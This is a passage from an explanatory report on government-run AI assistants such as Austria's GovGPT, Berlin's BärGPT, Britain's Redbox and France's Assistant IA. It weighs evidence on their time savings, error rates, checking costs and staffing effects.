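This is probably the best of the three British estimates, but it does not come from an experiment. Licences went to volunteers and to people nominated by colleagues, and nobody had measured how they worked before the trial. If the users were already faster than their colleagues, some of the 19 minutes is not due to Copilot. The regression can adjust only for characteristics the survey covered, which did not include, for example, being well organised.

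### Why stopwatches and payrolls give different answers

Timing a task avoids relying on people's memory of how long it took. The Department for Business and Trade watched six people work with Copilot and five without it, and an analyst scored the results without knowing who had used the tool. Copilot users took an average of 12 minutes and 37 seconds to summarise reports, while the others took 41 minutes and 34 seconds. The Copilot users' summaries were also more accurate. For emails, the difference in time was 13 seconds.

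In Excel data analysis, however, Copilot users were slower and less accurate than the others. They took about 25 minutes, compared with about 20 and a half, and scored 1.5 out of 5 for accuracy, compared with 2.7. In the diaries, data analysis had looked like one of the tool's greatest strengths. Eleven people are far too few for a firm conclusion, and the two groups may have differed in skill, but the result shows why a department should not plan staff cuts based on diaries alone.

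Larger experiments have assigned participants to groups at random, which makes the groups comparable at the start. In 2023 the economists Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave 453 professionals short writing tasks like those they did at work. Those with access to ChatGPT needed about 40 percent less time, and graders rated their texts 18 percent higher. The effect is large but applies to one kind of task. An official who drafts texts for 48 minutes of an eight-hour day would save 19 minutes at that rate, or 4 percent of her day. If she spends the rest of the day in meetings and on the phone, a better writing tool cannot save her much more time.

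Eleanor Dillon and colleagues, some of them at Microsoft, randomly gave Copilot to about half of a group of more than 7,000 office workers and tracked the group's activity through the software's records. Workers who got Copilot spent a little over an hour less on email per week. Their time in meetings, which an individual can't shorten unless the others agree, hardly changed.

Surveys can even show that AI saved time when it slowed people down. In early 2025 the research organisation METR gave 16 experienced programmers real tasks and decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. They took 19 percent longer with AI, but afterwards they believed it had made them 20 percent faster. AI programming tools have improved enormously since then, so the slowdown is weak evidence about today's tools. The misjudgement is more likely to last, because it concerns people's sense of time.

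The economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations in 2023 and 2024 and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. Chatbot users reported saving about 3 percent of their working time on average, but the researchers found no measurable effect on earnings or recorded hours in any of the occupations.

These results can all be correct. Suppose ten officials each save 26 minutes a day. Together they free more than four hours, about half a post, but each still has a full workload and works until the usual time. Their salaries follow a fixed scale, so the payroll does not change. To save a post, their manager has to wait until someone retires, then divide that person's work among the others, who would use the time they save to do it. Payroll data show a change only then, and they don't capture better letters or shorter waiting times,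 which matter to citizens even if no post disappears.

The Danish data are from the first two years after ChatGPT appeared, when many employers were still experimenting with it. Effects on staffing may take longer to appear. For now, the data are a reason to doubt that time savings alone lead to smaller workforces.

### How often assistants are wrong

The British trials asked about errors but did not measure them properly. In the diaries of the Department for Business and Trade, 22 percent of respondents said they had come across false or misleading information presented as fact. Another 43 percent said they had not, 11 percent were unsure, and most of the rest did not answer. These are shares of people, so they cannot be used to work out how many answers were wrong. They also leave out any errors that respondents did not notice.

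Errors varied with the task. Interviewees who used Copilot only to polish the grammar and tone of their own emails reported no hallucinations, which is plausible because they had supplied the facts themselves. A finance official in the cross-government trial complained that Copilot handled complex data poorly and often relied on outside sources without a built-in check. The Government Digital Service also reported that when participants gave Copilot's agents a folder of documents, the agents had trouble identifying which documents they had used for an answer. GovGPT's knowledge libraries do a similar job and may share this weakness.

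In 2025 the European Broadcasting Union ran one of the larger tests of AI assistants that included German. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters, including German ones, rated about 3,000 answers that four popular assistants gave to questions about the news. They found at least one significant problem in 45 percent of the answers and major accuracy problems in 20 percent. Missing or misleading sources were the most common problem.

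These rates can't be applied to GovGPT, because the assistants had to search the web for recent events, which is harder than summarising an uploaded report, and newer models probably make fewer mistakes. The study's method is still useful. Specialists read the answers in their own language, looked for defined types of error and published the results. The BRZ or an outside institute could do the same with 200 summaries of Austrian files. The test should record omissions separately from false statements, since document retrieval can miss a decisive passage even when everything in the summary is correct.

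### Whether people notice a confident mistake

The government relies on officials to catch the model's mistakes, but an experiment with 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group suggests that these can be hard to spot. In 2023 Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave about half of the consultants a business case with a spreadsheet and interview notes. They designed the case so that GPT-4, the AI of the time, would probably reach a convincing but wrong conclusion, while a careful reader of the notes could find the right one.

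About 84 percent of participants who worked on this case without AI solved it correctly, compared with 70 percent of those who had the AI and only 60 percent of those who had also received a short introduction to using it well. The participants were highly educated and knew that their work would be graded. The AI's answers read well, and many participants seem to have relied on them instead of doing their own analysis.

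The introduction did not help on this task and may have made people too confident. Any courses the Chancellery offers on writing requests should probably include examples where the assistant is wrong, so that officials practise finding the mistake. The other half of the consultants worked on ideas for a new product, and the AI made them faster and improved their work. This makes the problem harder, because people who use a tool that is right nineteen times out of twenty come to see checking as a waste of time.

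The newest models would probably solve this case. They make fewer obvious mistakes, but the remaining ones may be harder to find. An official who has gone months without seeing an error is unlikely to read the 200th summary as carefully as the first.

### What checking costs

In the diaries, people told the Department for Business and Trade that they spent less time on quality assurance with Copilot than without it for 51 percent of emails and 48 percent of meeting notes. They reported spending more time in 30 percent of the entries on presentations and 29 percent of those on reviewing code.

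People may have checked less because the text had fewer typing errors, or because it looked finished and they did not read it closely. The diaries cannot show which explanation is right, and the evaluators noted that checking was inconsistent across people and tasks.

How much checking is worthwhile depends on the error rate. In a hypothetical example, a summary saves 30 minutes, but a decisive error that nobody catches leads to eight hours of extra work on letters, a complaint and a new decision. A check takes 15 minutes and catches four out of five errors.

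If 5 percent of summaries contain such an error, an official who never checks them loses an average of 24 minutes per summary to later repairs, leaving a net saving of 6 minutes. If she checks every summary, she spends 15 minutes checking and loses about 5 to errors she misses, leaving a net saving of 10 minutes. If only 1 percent of summaries contain such an error, she saves 25 minutes without checking and 14 with it. Both approaches save the same amount of time at an error rate of about 4 percent.

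This calculation treats an applicant's lost benefit as eight hours of office work, which is not its value in law or to the applicant. In casework, the official should therefore check even when checking is expected to take more time than it saves. The calculation is more useful for internal notes, but it needs an error rate for GovGPT, which is missing. Without one, no ministry can tell its staff how much checking is sensible or know whether the time savings in a survey are real, because someone else often has to correct the errors later.

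### The staffing sum

Pröll's two numbers can now be set against the trial results. Take 100 employees, of whom 44 retire within thirteen years. If the government replaces half of them, 22 posts stay empty and 78 people remain:

1 − 0.44 × 0.5 = 0.78

To keep total output the same, each of them has to produce 28 percent more than before (1 / 0.78 = 1.28). Saving 26 minutes in an eight-hour day frees 5.4 percent of working time. With that time, a person can produce 5.7 percent more in a full day (480 / 454 = 1.057), about a fifth of the increase needed.

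The cuts the cabinet has decided on are much smaller. The table compares the two cases on the assumption that every employee saves that time every day and uses all of it for work that would otherwise not get done.

| | 44% retire, half replaced for thirteen years | 6% cut by the end of 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| Staff who remain | 78% | 94% |
| Additional output needed per person | 28% | 6% |
| Time each person must save per day | 106 minutes | 29 minutes |
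| Output if everyone saves 26 minutes | 82% of today's level | 99% |
| Output if everyone saves 19 minutes | 81% of today's level | 98% |

An assistant like Copilot would almost close the gap left by the cuts already decided, but it would fall far short with the long-term figures. Pröll's case for GovGPT is therefore stronger if he means the next three years than if he means the whole wave of retirements he cites. Even then, it depends on generous assumptions. If the average saving were nine minutes, as in the pessimistic reading of the British survey, output after the decided cuts would fall to 96 percent.

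For the 22 percent figure to be accurate, the refilling rule would have to last for all thirteen years, but Grüner said it ends in 2030. The rule would also have to cover everyone in the 44 percent, but teachers, police officers and most other federal employees are exempt. New employees would have to be as productive as the ones who retired, which is unlikely in the first year or two. The amount of work would also have to stay the same, but a new law can add more work in a month than an AI assistant saves in a year, and a simpler law can reduce work by as much.

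Another difficulty is that retirements do not happen in the offices where GovGPT saves the most time. If an office of eight loses two people and replaces one, each of the remaining seven needs to save about an hour a day. The average time saved across the whole service does little to help them unless the ministry can move posts between offices.

### What carries over to GovGPT

British civil servants and Austrian officials do much the same work with text, such as drafting letters, shortening reports and finding the passage in a long document that answers a minister's question. The general pattern from the British trials will probably hold in Austria, with large time savings on summaries and first drafts, small ones on emails, and little benefit where every word matters. Legal staff in the Department for Business and Trade found Copilot less useful for this reason. Austrian ministries also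 do a good deal of work that needs precise wording, because they prepare laws and write formal decisions.

The size of the saving is less certain because GovGPT lacks some of Copilot's features. Transcribing and summarising meetings was the most common use in the British diaries and accounted for more than a quarter of the corrected savings. GovGPT did not transcribe meetings at launch, and a separate tool for this is still in preparation. Without meetings, the corrected saving falls from 24 minutes a day to about 18.

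Copilot also works inside the programs that people already have open, whereas an official who wants GovGPT to improve an email probably has to copy the text into a browser and back. When the average saving per email is 12 minutes or less, a minute of copying matters, and it can cancel the benefit for a three-line reply. The AI functions in the ELAK may be closer to Copilot in this respect because they work where the files are.

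GovGPT also uses a different model from the British trials, which used models from late 2024. Today's models are much better at long documents and complicated questions, so GovGPT should benefit even if its Mistral model is behind the best. But nobody has published how well that model handles Austrian legal German, in which a "Bescheid" is a formal decision that a citizen can contest, not just a piece of information. A model that usually gets this right can still choose the wrong word in a letter, and the recipient may then miss a deadline.

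GovGPT is also meant for everyone, including people who have no interest in it, whereas most participants in the British trials had volunteered or been nominated. The Department for Business and Trade found no significant difference in satisfaction between volunteers and randomly chosen staff, but only about 54 of its diaries came from the random group. Training may help to close any gap between enthusiasts and other staff. People who had spent at least two hours teaching themselves were clearly more satisfied, while the department's own courses mostly made no visible difference. However, enthusiasts are more likely to teach themselves, so the training may not be the cause.

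Some employees benefited in ways other than saving time. Neurodiverse employees were more likely to recommend Copilot, and one with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder said it had "levelled the playing field". A hard-of-hearing official could relax in meetings because she no longer feared missing something. Austria could reasonably introduce an assistant for such reasons even if it saved the average employee only a few minutes.

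Larger savings would probably have to come from automating whole procedures. A better model may cut the time for a summary from 12 minutes to 5, but an official still has to open the file, read the result and decide. If software handled the ordinary cases from start to finish, officials would see only the unusual ones. For example, if the planned check of travel expenses saved ten minutes on each of about 1.3 million business trips a year, it would free some 217,000 hours, or roughly 130 full-time posts at 1,650 hours a year. That is 7 percent of the 1,848 posts that the finance ministry expects to disappear.

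Austria could run its own trial of how GovGPT affects time and errors, because the ministries are adding users in stages. If a ministry chose at random which offices get access first, it could compare them for three months with the offices still waiting, measuring how long each takes to close similar files and how many corrections follow. It would have to do this before everyone has access.

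## What other governments' own assistants show

Austria launched GovGPT after other governments had introduced their own assistants. Hamburg's administration has had one since 2024, some British officials were also using one by then, and Berlin launched a tool much like GovGPT eight months before Austria did. When GovGPT launched, News.at reported that Pröll wants to be a pioneer in Europe with it. Austria could still lead, for example in how many officials the assistant reaches or how much of the system the government runs itself.

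Nearly all public information about these tools comes from the people who built or run them. Their reports are good evidence that an administration can build an assistant. They often give the number of users and the reason the tool ended, and occasionally its cost. They offer little evidence on whether officials do more or better work, because the teams rarely compared users with similar colleagues who had no access. Teams also have more reason to write about a launch than about a tool that nobody used.

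### Berlin and Munich

BärGPT is probably GovGPT's closest relative. CityLAB Berlin, a public innovation lab, developed it with the Senate Chancellery and opened it to all employees of the Berlin administration on 25 November 2025. *BärGPT* (Hinterding, 2025) gives reasons for building it that resemble Pröll's. About 30 percent of the staff will retire by 2030. In a survey that was not representative, CityLAB also asked workshop participants how they used AI at work, and the most common answer was "very secretly".

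Like GovGPT, BärGPT offers a free chat and searches documents that users upload. It also shows the sources behind answers from documents, exports texts to Word and includes a collection of the rules Berlin officials need most, so they don't each have to upload them. The Chancellery in Vienna does not appear to have announced any of these last three features for GovGPT.

BärGPT, Berlin's assistant, sends requests over the internet to Mistral Small 3.2, which Berlin does not run on its own machines. A certified cloud provider in Germany runs BärGPT's database. Hinterding said local hardware would have been expensive and much less powerful. CityLAB also considered the state's own infrastructure, but Berlin's administrative network lacked the modern cloud environment the developers needed. Austria's clearest advantage over Berlin is that it already had such an environment at the BRZ.

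Hinterding also saw basically no problem with using personal data in BärGPT, because nobody trains the model on it. This argument is weak, since an authority needs a legal basis to process personal data even without training. Berlin was still preparing the legal basis at launch and expected it in early 2026.

BärGPT began as a prototype and should become a permanent part of the administration's digital workplace, according to *BärGPT*, a project description by Technologiestiftung Berlin, the foundation behind CityLAB. Employees can use the tool free of charge, but neither account gives a price or the number of users.

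Munich's assistant, MUCGPT, is older. *Nachnutzung generativer KI-Systeme* (Tiemann and Wachsmann, 2026) dates its regular use to February 2023, less than three months after ChatGPT came out, so the date may refer to an early internal version. The city's IT department runs the application but connects it to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in Microsoft's cloud, so it forbids staff to enter personal data. Employees can build small assistants for particular tasks, such as rewriting a letter in plain language, and share them with colleagues.

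Munich's MUCGPT saves the chat history only in the user's browser, so there is no central archive for an attacker to steal. That would also make it harder to reconstruct how a wrong summary got into a decision. The city has published the code, and Stuttgart has adopted the software.

### How seven German tools differ

Tiemann and Wachsmann wrote their preliminary study for the IT Planning Council, where Germany's federal and state governments coordinate their IT. They compared seven systems, using public information and interviews with the people responsible for them, and covered developments up to October 2025. They didn't report how many people used the systems or test their answers.

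The systems differ most in their independence from suppliers. Hesse's AIGude used only a Mistral model, which ran on five graphics processors reserved for it in the state's own cloud. Hamburg's LLMoin used only OpenAI's models in Microsoft's cloud, although the city planned local ones. KIPITZ, the platform of the federal IT centre ITZBund, offered about 50 models on the centre's hardware. Each federal authority could choose among them or connect a cloud model for harmless tasks. One KIPITZ installation may process documents at Germany's lowest level of classification. GovGPT appears to offer less choice than KIPITZ, since Pröll has named only one supplier.

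North Rhine-Westphalia's NRW.Genius divides data into three levels of protection. Sensitive and personal data stay with models on the state's hardware, ordinary data can go to approved cloud models, and data that need no protection go to models in Microsoft's cloud. Austria could use a similar scheme under its cabinet's exception for cloud services, though requests that mix public and confidential text would still be hard to sort.

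Only MUCGPT and Baden-Württemberg's F13 had published their software in full under open-source licences. Hesse built parts of AIGude from F13's components, and the Foreign Office's cloud platform, PLAIN, runs a copy of F13. The BRZ does not appear to have published GovGPT's code, so a German state could not reuse it in the same way.

The tools look more alike on trustworthiness. All the projects offer training material, and many supply ready-made prompts so that beginners do not have to write their own. Tiemann and Wachsmann could not establish how far the systems check whether answers are correct, so their comparison of German tools contains no error rates. They considered answers easiest to verify when the tool links them to stored documents.

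Other authorities can reuse an assistant by logging in to a system that someone else runs, as Hamburg's partners do with LLMoin, or by installing the software themselves, as Stuttgart did. Logging in is easier and leaves much of the legal and security work to the operator. Installing the software gives an authority more freedom, but the authority needs its own specialists and has to write its own data protection documents. Austria's ministries use GovGPT by logging in, and the provinces would do the same if they joined.

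KIPITZ also offers one way to divide the costs, a question Austria had left open in March. An authority that wants to join pays for hardware, which ITZBund runs, and receives a token allowance based on the hardware's capacity. Each authority therefore pays the costs it causes, as the Austrian cabinet wants, and the pooled hardware is used more fully than if every authority ran its own. But an authority has to guess its needs before its staff have got used to the tool.

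Tiemann and Wachsmann concluded that a single AI platform for all of Germany's administration was unrealistic for now. Many projects were well advanced, their users had different needs, and the technology was changing too fast to prevent parallel work. They recommended common interfaces instead, so that one state could use another's component in its own system.

Pröll takes the opposite approach. In September he said he did not want to build AI in the administration as a collection of isolated solutions, according to APA-OTS. Austria can attempt this more easily because 13 ministries and one IT company have far fewer interests to reconcile than 16 German states and their municipalities. The German researchers' more relaxed view of parallel work also points to a drawback of a shared tool. If GovGPT handles a certain kind of document badly, every ministry has the same problem and no parallel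 system to compare it with.

### Why Britain gave up Redbox

Redbox did much the same job as GovGPT until the British government closed it. The government's Incubator for AI (i.AI) built it when departments had no access to Copilot or ChatGPT products and the Cabinet Office banned ChatGPT, according to *Redbox*, the public record of the tool from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Officials could upload documents and choose between models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the system ran on Amazon's cloud.

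In February 2025, about 2,000 people in three central organisations used Redbox, and about 150 more joined each week. It processed 7,000 documents that month, or about 3.5 per user, which seems modest for a tool meant to help with long documents. DSIT noted that some people used only the chat and might expect it to work like a search engine. Austrian officials could easily do the same with GovGPT's free chat.

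The tool peaked at 5,330 users, according to the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*. In October 2025, i.AI announced that it was winding the tool down after serving more than 6,000 officials, according to *Insights*, its list of publications. It retired the code in December.

The government explained that technology companies had begun to build secure language models into programs that officials already used, often under existing contracts. It also cited the Copilot trial, in which participants reported saving about two weeks a year. Global Government Forum's *UK closes AI pilots amid ‘strategic changes’ to prioritise legacy tech overhaul* (2026) quotes a letter in which the minister Ian Murray told a parliamentary committee that "more modern, widely available platforms" had superseded several of the closed pilots.

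Redbox lost its purpose when departments could get something similar elsewhere, but this doesn't mean it worked badly. Its developers usually released a new version more than once a week, and that effort is hard to justify if a comparable assistant seems to come with the office software. However, the supplier can raise the price once thousands of officials depend on it.

Austria has a stronger reason than Britain to keep its own tool. Redbox already used American models on an American company's cloud, so Britain gave up little independence by switching to Microsoft. The Austrian government built GovGPT largely to avoid such dependence, and a Copilot licence would not give it the same control. But if Microsoft offered the ministries a cheap assistant inside Word and Outlook, the BRZ would have to defend GovGPT's cost mainly on sovereignty grounds, and officials might prefer the more convenient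 product.

### The British tools that survived

One tool developed from Redbox is still in use. The Department for Business and Trade, which also ran one of the Copilot trials, got Redbox working within a month in 2024 and then developed it separately. *From Redbox to DBT Assist* (Dennen and Chernbumroong, 2026) describes how the team moved away from a general chatbot. Users now choose tools for particular jobs, such as checking a submission to a minister for unclear arguments and thin evidence, or finding information about companies in internal databases. DBT Assist gives page numbers when it cites sources. Apolitical's *DBT Assist* describes it as still in use after the government renamed the department.

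Government communicators also have a specialised assistant, Assist, which the Cabinet Office started testing in November 2023. Staff in more than 200 government organisations have used it, according to the Cabinet Office's *The people factor*. Unlike an ordinary office assistant, it builds the profession's guidelines into its answers. The Cabinet Office also claims that Assist has saved thousands of hours, but that could be very little per person when spread over 200 organisations and several years.

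Some of Redbox's engineers moved to narrow tools, whose results are easier to check. One of these, Consult, sorts responses to public consultations by theme. For a review of the water industry, it sorted more than 50,000 responses in about two hours for £240, and experts spent another 22 hours checking the result.

The UK government emphasised that Consult agreed with at least one of two expert groups 83 percent of the time, while the groups agreed with each other only 55 percent of the time. That comparison favours Consult, because matching either of two groups is easier than matching one particular group. The F1 score, a measure of agreement that reaches 1 when two sets of answers are identical, is fairer. Consult scored 0.79 and 0.82 against the two groups, which scored 0.74 against each other. This is still a good result, and i.AI could measure it only because Consult has one defined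 task. Designing such a test for everything officials ask GovGPT would be much harder, but the BRZ could design one for summaries of one kind of file.

### France's trial with Mistral

France built shared AI infrastructure first. Its digital directorate, DINUM, set up an incubator for AI projects in summer 2023 and later offered ministries Albert API, according to a government answer published by the Assemblée nationale. The service gives administrations access to several AI models through one secure interface, so they don't have to build their own systems. The OECD's database entry *Albert API* (2026) described it as running in July 2026. Albert API corresponds to the BRZ's model service, and France tested its counterpart to GovGPT under the name Assistant IA.

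France's digital directorate, DINUM, agreed with the finance ministry to test Mistral's proprietary models until June 2026 (DINUM, 2025). The models ran on infrastructure reserved for the project at the French cloud company Outscale, under SecNumCloud, France's strict security standard for cloud services. France relied on a private operator, whereas Austria uses the BRZ, but both governments chose Mistral.

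France began a trial of its Assistant IA in December 2025 with 10,000 licences. The pilot evaluation by France's directorate for public transformation (DITP), *Expérimentation de l’Assistant IA dans la fonction publique* (2026), is the best available hint of how officials may react to GovGPT. DITP surveyed testers in the economy, finance and justice ministries. Of those who answered, 75 percent found the assistant useful for their job and 65 percent would recommend it to a colleague.

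Two other answers bear on the main Austrian argument for GovGPT. Among testers, 56 percent said the assistant led them to use services such as ChatGPT less often at work, but 57 percent thought other AI tools met their needs better. A state assistant can apparently draw people away from public chatbots even when many of them consider it worse, but it doesn't draw everyone away. In a French survey from April 2026, modernisation.gouv.fr's *Perception des agents publics sur l’arrivée de l’IA au travail* (2026), 55 percent of respondents said they used AI tools outside their employer's official framework.

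DITP also timed 33 volunteers in an experiment. One group answered a chain of emails without AI and then summarised a six-page document with it. The other group used AI for the email but not the summary. The assistant cut the average time for the summary from 33 to 28 minutes and for the email from 21 to 19. Two independent markers graded the work done with AI slightly higher, by 1.3 points out of 20 for summaries and one point for emails.

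These savings are much smaller than those in the British stopwatch test of Copilot, where summaries took less than a third of the usual time. With so few people in either test, the difference could be due to the tasks or the participants. DITP warned against applying its results to all public employees. Its testers were unusual, since 86 percent belonged to the highest grades and only 20 percent were beginners with AI. The last survey in the economy and finance ministries drew 465 replies, down from 1,359 in the first, so people who had lost interest are probably underrepresented.

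Distrust of the answers was the most common obstacle to using the assistant, and 76 percent of respondents in the final survey named errors as a risk. One manager thought the assistant saved no time overall, because managers had to approve everything. DITP's researchers used the term "debt" for cases like this, where the time one person saves today leaves someone else with checking, correcting or relearning a skill later.

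In June 2026, French Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu announced a single assistant for about a million state employees as part of €655 million in additional AI spending, according to The Next Web's *France to spend €655m on AI and a single chatbot*. The money also covers computing capacity, research and support for companies. The announcement did not include a supplier or a starting date. The French inspectorates IGAS, IGF and IGA backed the general idea in *AI and the public administration* (2026), arguing that the state can end the unofficial use of AI only by giving all officials secure general tools.

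The inspectorates also published some of the few spending figures available. From 2023 to 2025, the ministries set aside €26.2 million for AI, the employment agency France Travail €18.7 million and DINUM €8.7 million. These sums cover all kinds of AI projects, so they give only a rough sense of scale. The inspectorates criticised the funding as fragmented and found that the state's method for evaluating projects left out indirect costs and the cost over a system's whole life. Checking Austria's promise that sharing will save money requires counting both.

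### Is Austria a pioneer?

| Assistant and operator | Start | Model and hosting | Users | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GovGPT, BRZ | July 2026 | Mistral, in the BRZ's data centre | About 20,000 with access | Rollout under way |
| BärGPT, CityLAB Berlin | November 2025 | Mistral over the internet, database in a German cloud | No figure at launch | Test, with permanent use as the goal |
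| MUCGPT, city of Munich | February 2023 | GPT-4.1 in Microsoft's cloud | Not given in the German study | In use, also in Stuttgart |
| KIPITZ, ITZBund | Before October 2025 | About 50 models on ITZBund's hardware, others in the cloud | Not given in the German study | In use |
| Redbox, i.AI | 2024 or earlier | GPT, Claude and Gemini, on Amazon's cloud | 5,330 at its peak | Closed in December 2025 |
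| Assistant IA, DINUM | December 2025 | Mistral, in a certified French cloud | 10,000 licences | Trial until June 2026, national assistant announced |

Austria was not the first to give officials a state-run assistant. Hesse was already running a Mistral model on public infrastructure in 2025, before Austria did. GovGPT's functions are also standard now.

By September, more people had access to GovGPT than ever used Redbox or took part in the French trial. About 11 percent of Austria's federal employees had access, while the French licences covered about 1 percent of the people France's planned national assistant is meant to serve. If Austria completes its rollout before France starts its own, it could be among the first European countries to offer one state-run assistant to its entire central administration. The jury of the eGovernment competition praised this whole-of-government approach,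 according to APA-OTS.

Austria has been less open about GovGPT than Berlin, Britain and France have been about their own assistants. Berlin named the exact model it uses and published its code. Britain disclosed which models Redbox used, how long it kept data and what risks the developers saw. France published an evaluation in which most testers preferred other tools. The Austrian government could catch up quickly, since the BRZ already has most of this information and it would fit on a few pages.

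### Kaufmann's objection to language models

Stefan Kaufmann, an expert on open data and digital administration at Wikimedia Deutschland, doubts that this race is worth winning. He told Menhard (2026, *Digitalministerium will KI-Agenten für die Verwaltung*) that authorities keep their knowledge in PDFs, Word files and paper folders when they should store it as structured data that ordinary software can process. He criticises the German digital ministry for using language models to work around this problem instead of solving it.

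His main target is Spark Workflow, a set of AI agents for permit procedures. Kaufmann explained to Menhard (2026), in *Das sind Annahmen, die sich schwer belegen lassen*, that the program converts an applicant's documents into a simple text format. It then sends them to language models with fixed instructions to check whether the application is complete and plausible, and how the law applies to it. The digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, expects this to speed up permit procedures by up to 50 percent, down from the 80 percent he spoke of at the beginning of 2026.

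Kaufmann thinks such promises are hard to substantiate. The ministry has published the code, but he found no overall documentation, no test of whether the system does its job and no definition of an acceptable error rate. He suggests running one sample application through the program several times and comparing the results. He demands complete reliability for the automatic assessment of applications, though he concedes that this is a political question.

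Arithmetic is another reason to be sceptical. If a permit takes 20 months and officials spend four of them reading and checking documents, AI that did all of this instantly would shorten the procedure by only 20 percent. The rest of the time goes into steps such as waiting for expert reports, hearing objections and negotiating with other authorities. To halve the total, AI would have to shorten those steps as well.

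The ministry defends Spark as a way to process the files that exist today. State secretary Thomas Jarzombek told a parliamentary committee in April that Spark could check dozens of folders of expert reports for completeness and plausibility within hours. He argued that this would speed up procedures, improve decisions and help compensate for staff shortages and years of slow digitalisation. His argument is reasonable, because converting old records into structured data would take years, and officials can't wait that long to process current applications. But it justifies using Spark only if the tool is accurate enough, and finding that out requires the tests Kaufmann is asking for.

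His own alternative, rule-based software, also has limits. It gives the same answer every time, and officials can trace that answer back to the data. It works well when the law sets a number, such as an income limit, and it is clear from the data which of several legal meanings of "income" applies. It works less well when an official has to judge whether a noise report is convincing. Human caseworkers are not completely reliable, so a fairer test might be whether officials make fewer mistakes with the tool than without it.

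Kaufmann's criticism applies only partly to GovGPT. The Austrian government has not promised that GovGPT will speed up procedures by a certain percentage, and officials mostly use it for text that no database could replace, such as a 60-page evaluation of a housing subsidy that someone has to summarise. But his point about missing tests applies fully, because GovGPT has no published error rate either.

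The criticism is most relevant to the AI in the ELAK. According to APA-OTS, the Chancellery advertises that officials will no longer have to search long files page by page. For some questions, it would be better to store the answer separately. If every case had a data field for its next deadline, an official taking over from a sick colleague could look it up without asking a language model, which might find an older deadline in an earlier letter.

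Austria accepts part of this argument on paper. The cabinet promised in March to simplify procedures, and in June Pröll offered public employees less bureaucracy alongside the new tools, as APA-OTS reported. But until the government names the procedures it will simplify, the AI will be much further along than the reform that was supposed to accompany it. The government could start by listing the ten questions officials most often ask the ELAK assistant, because if a data field could answer a question, the administration should record that information differently.
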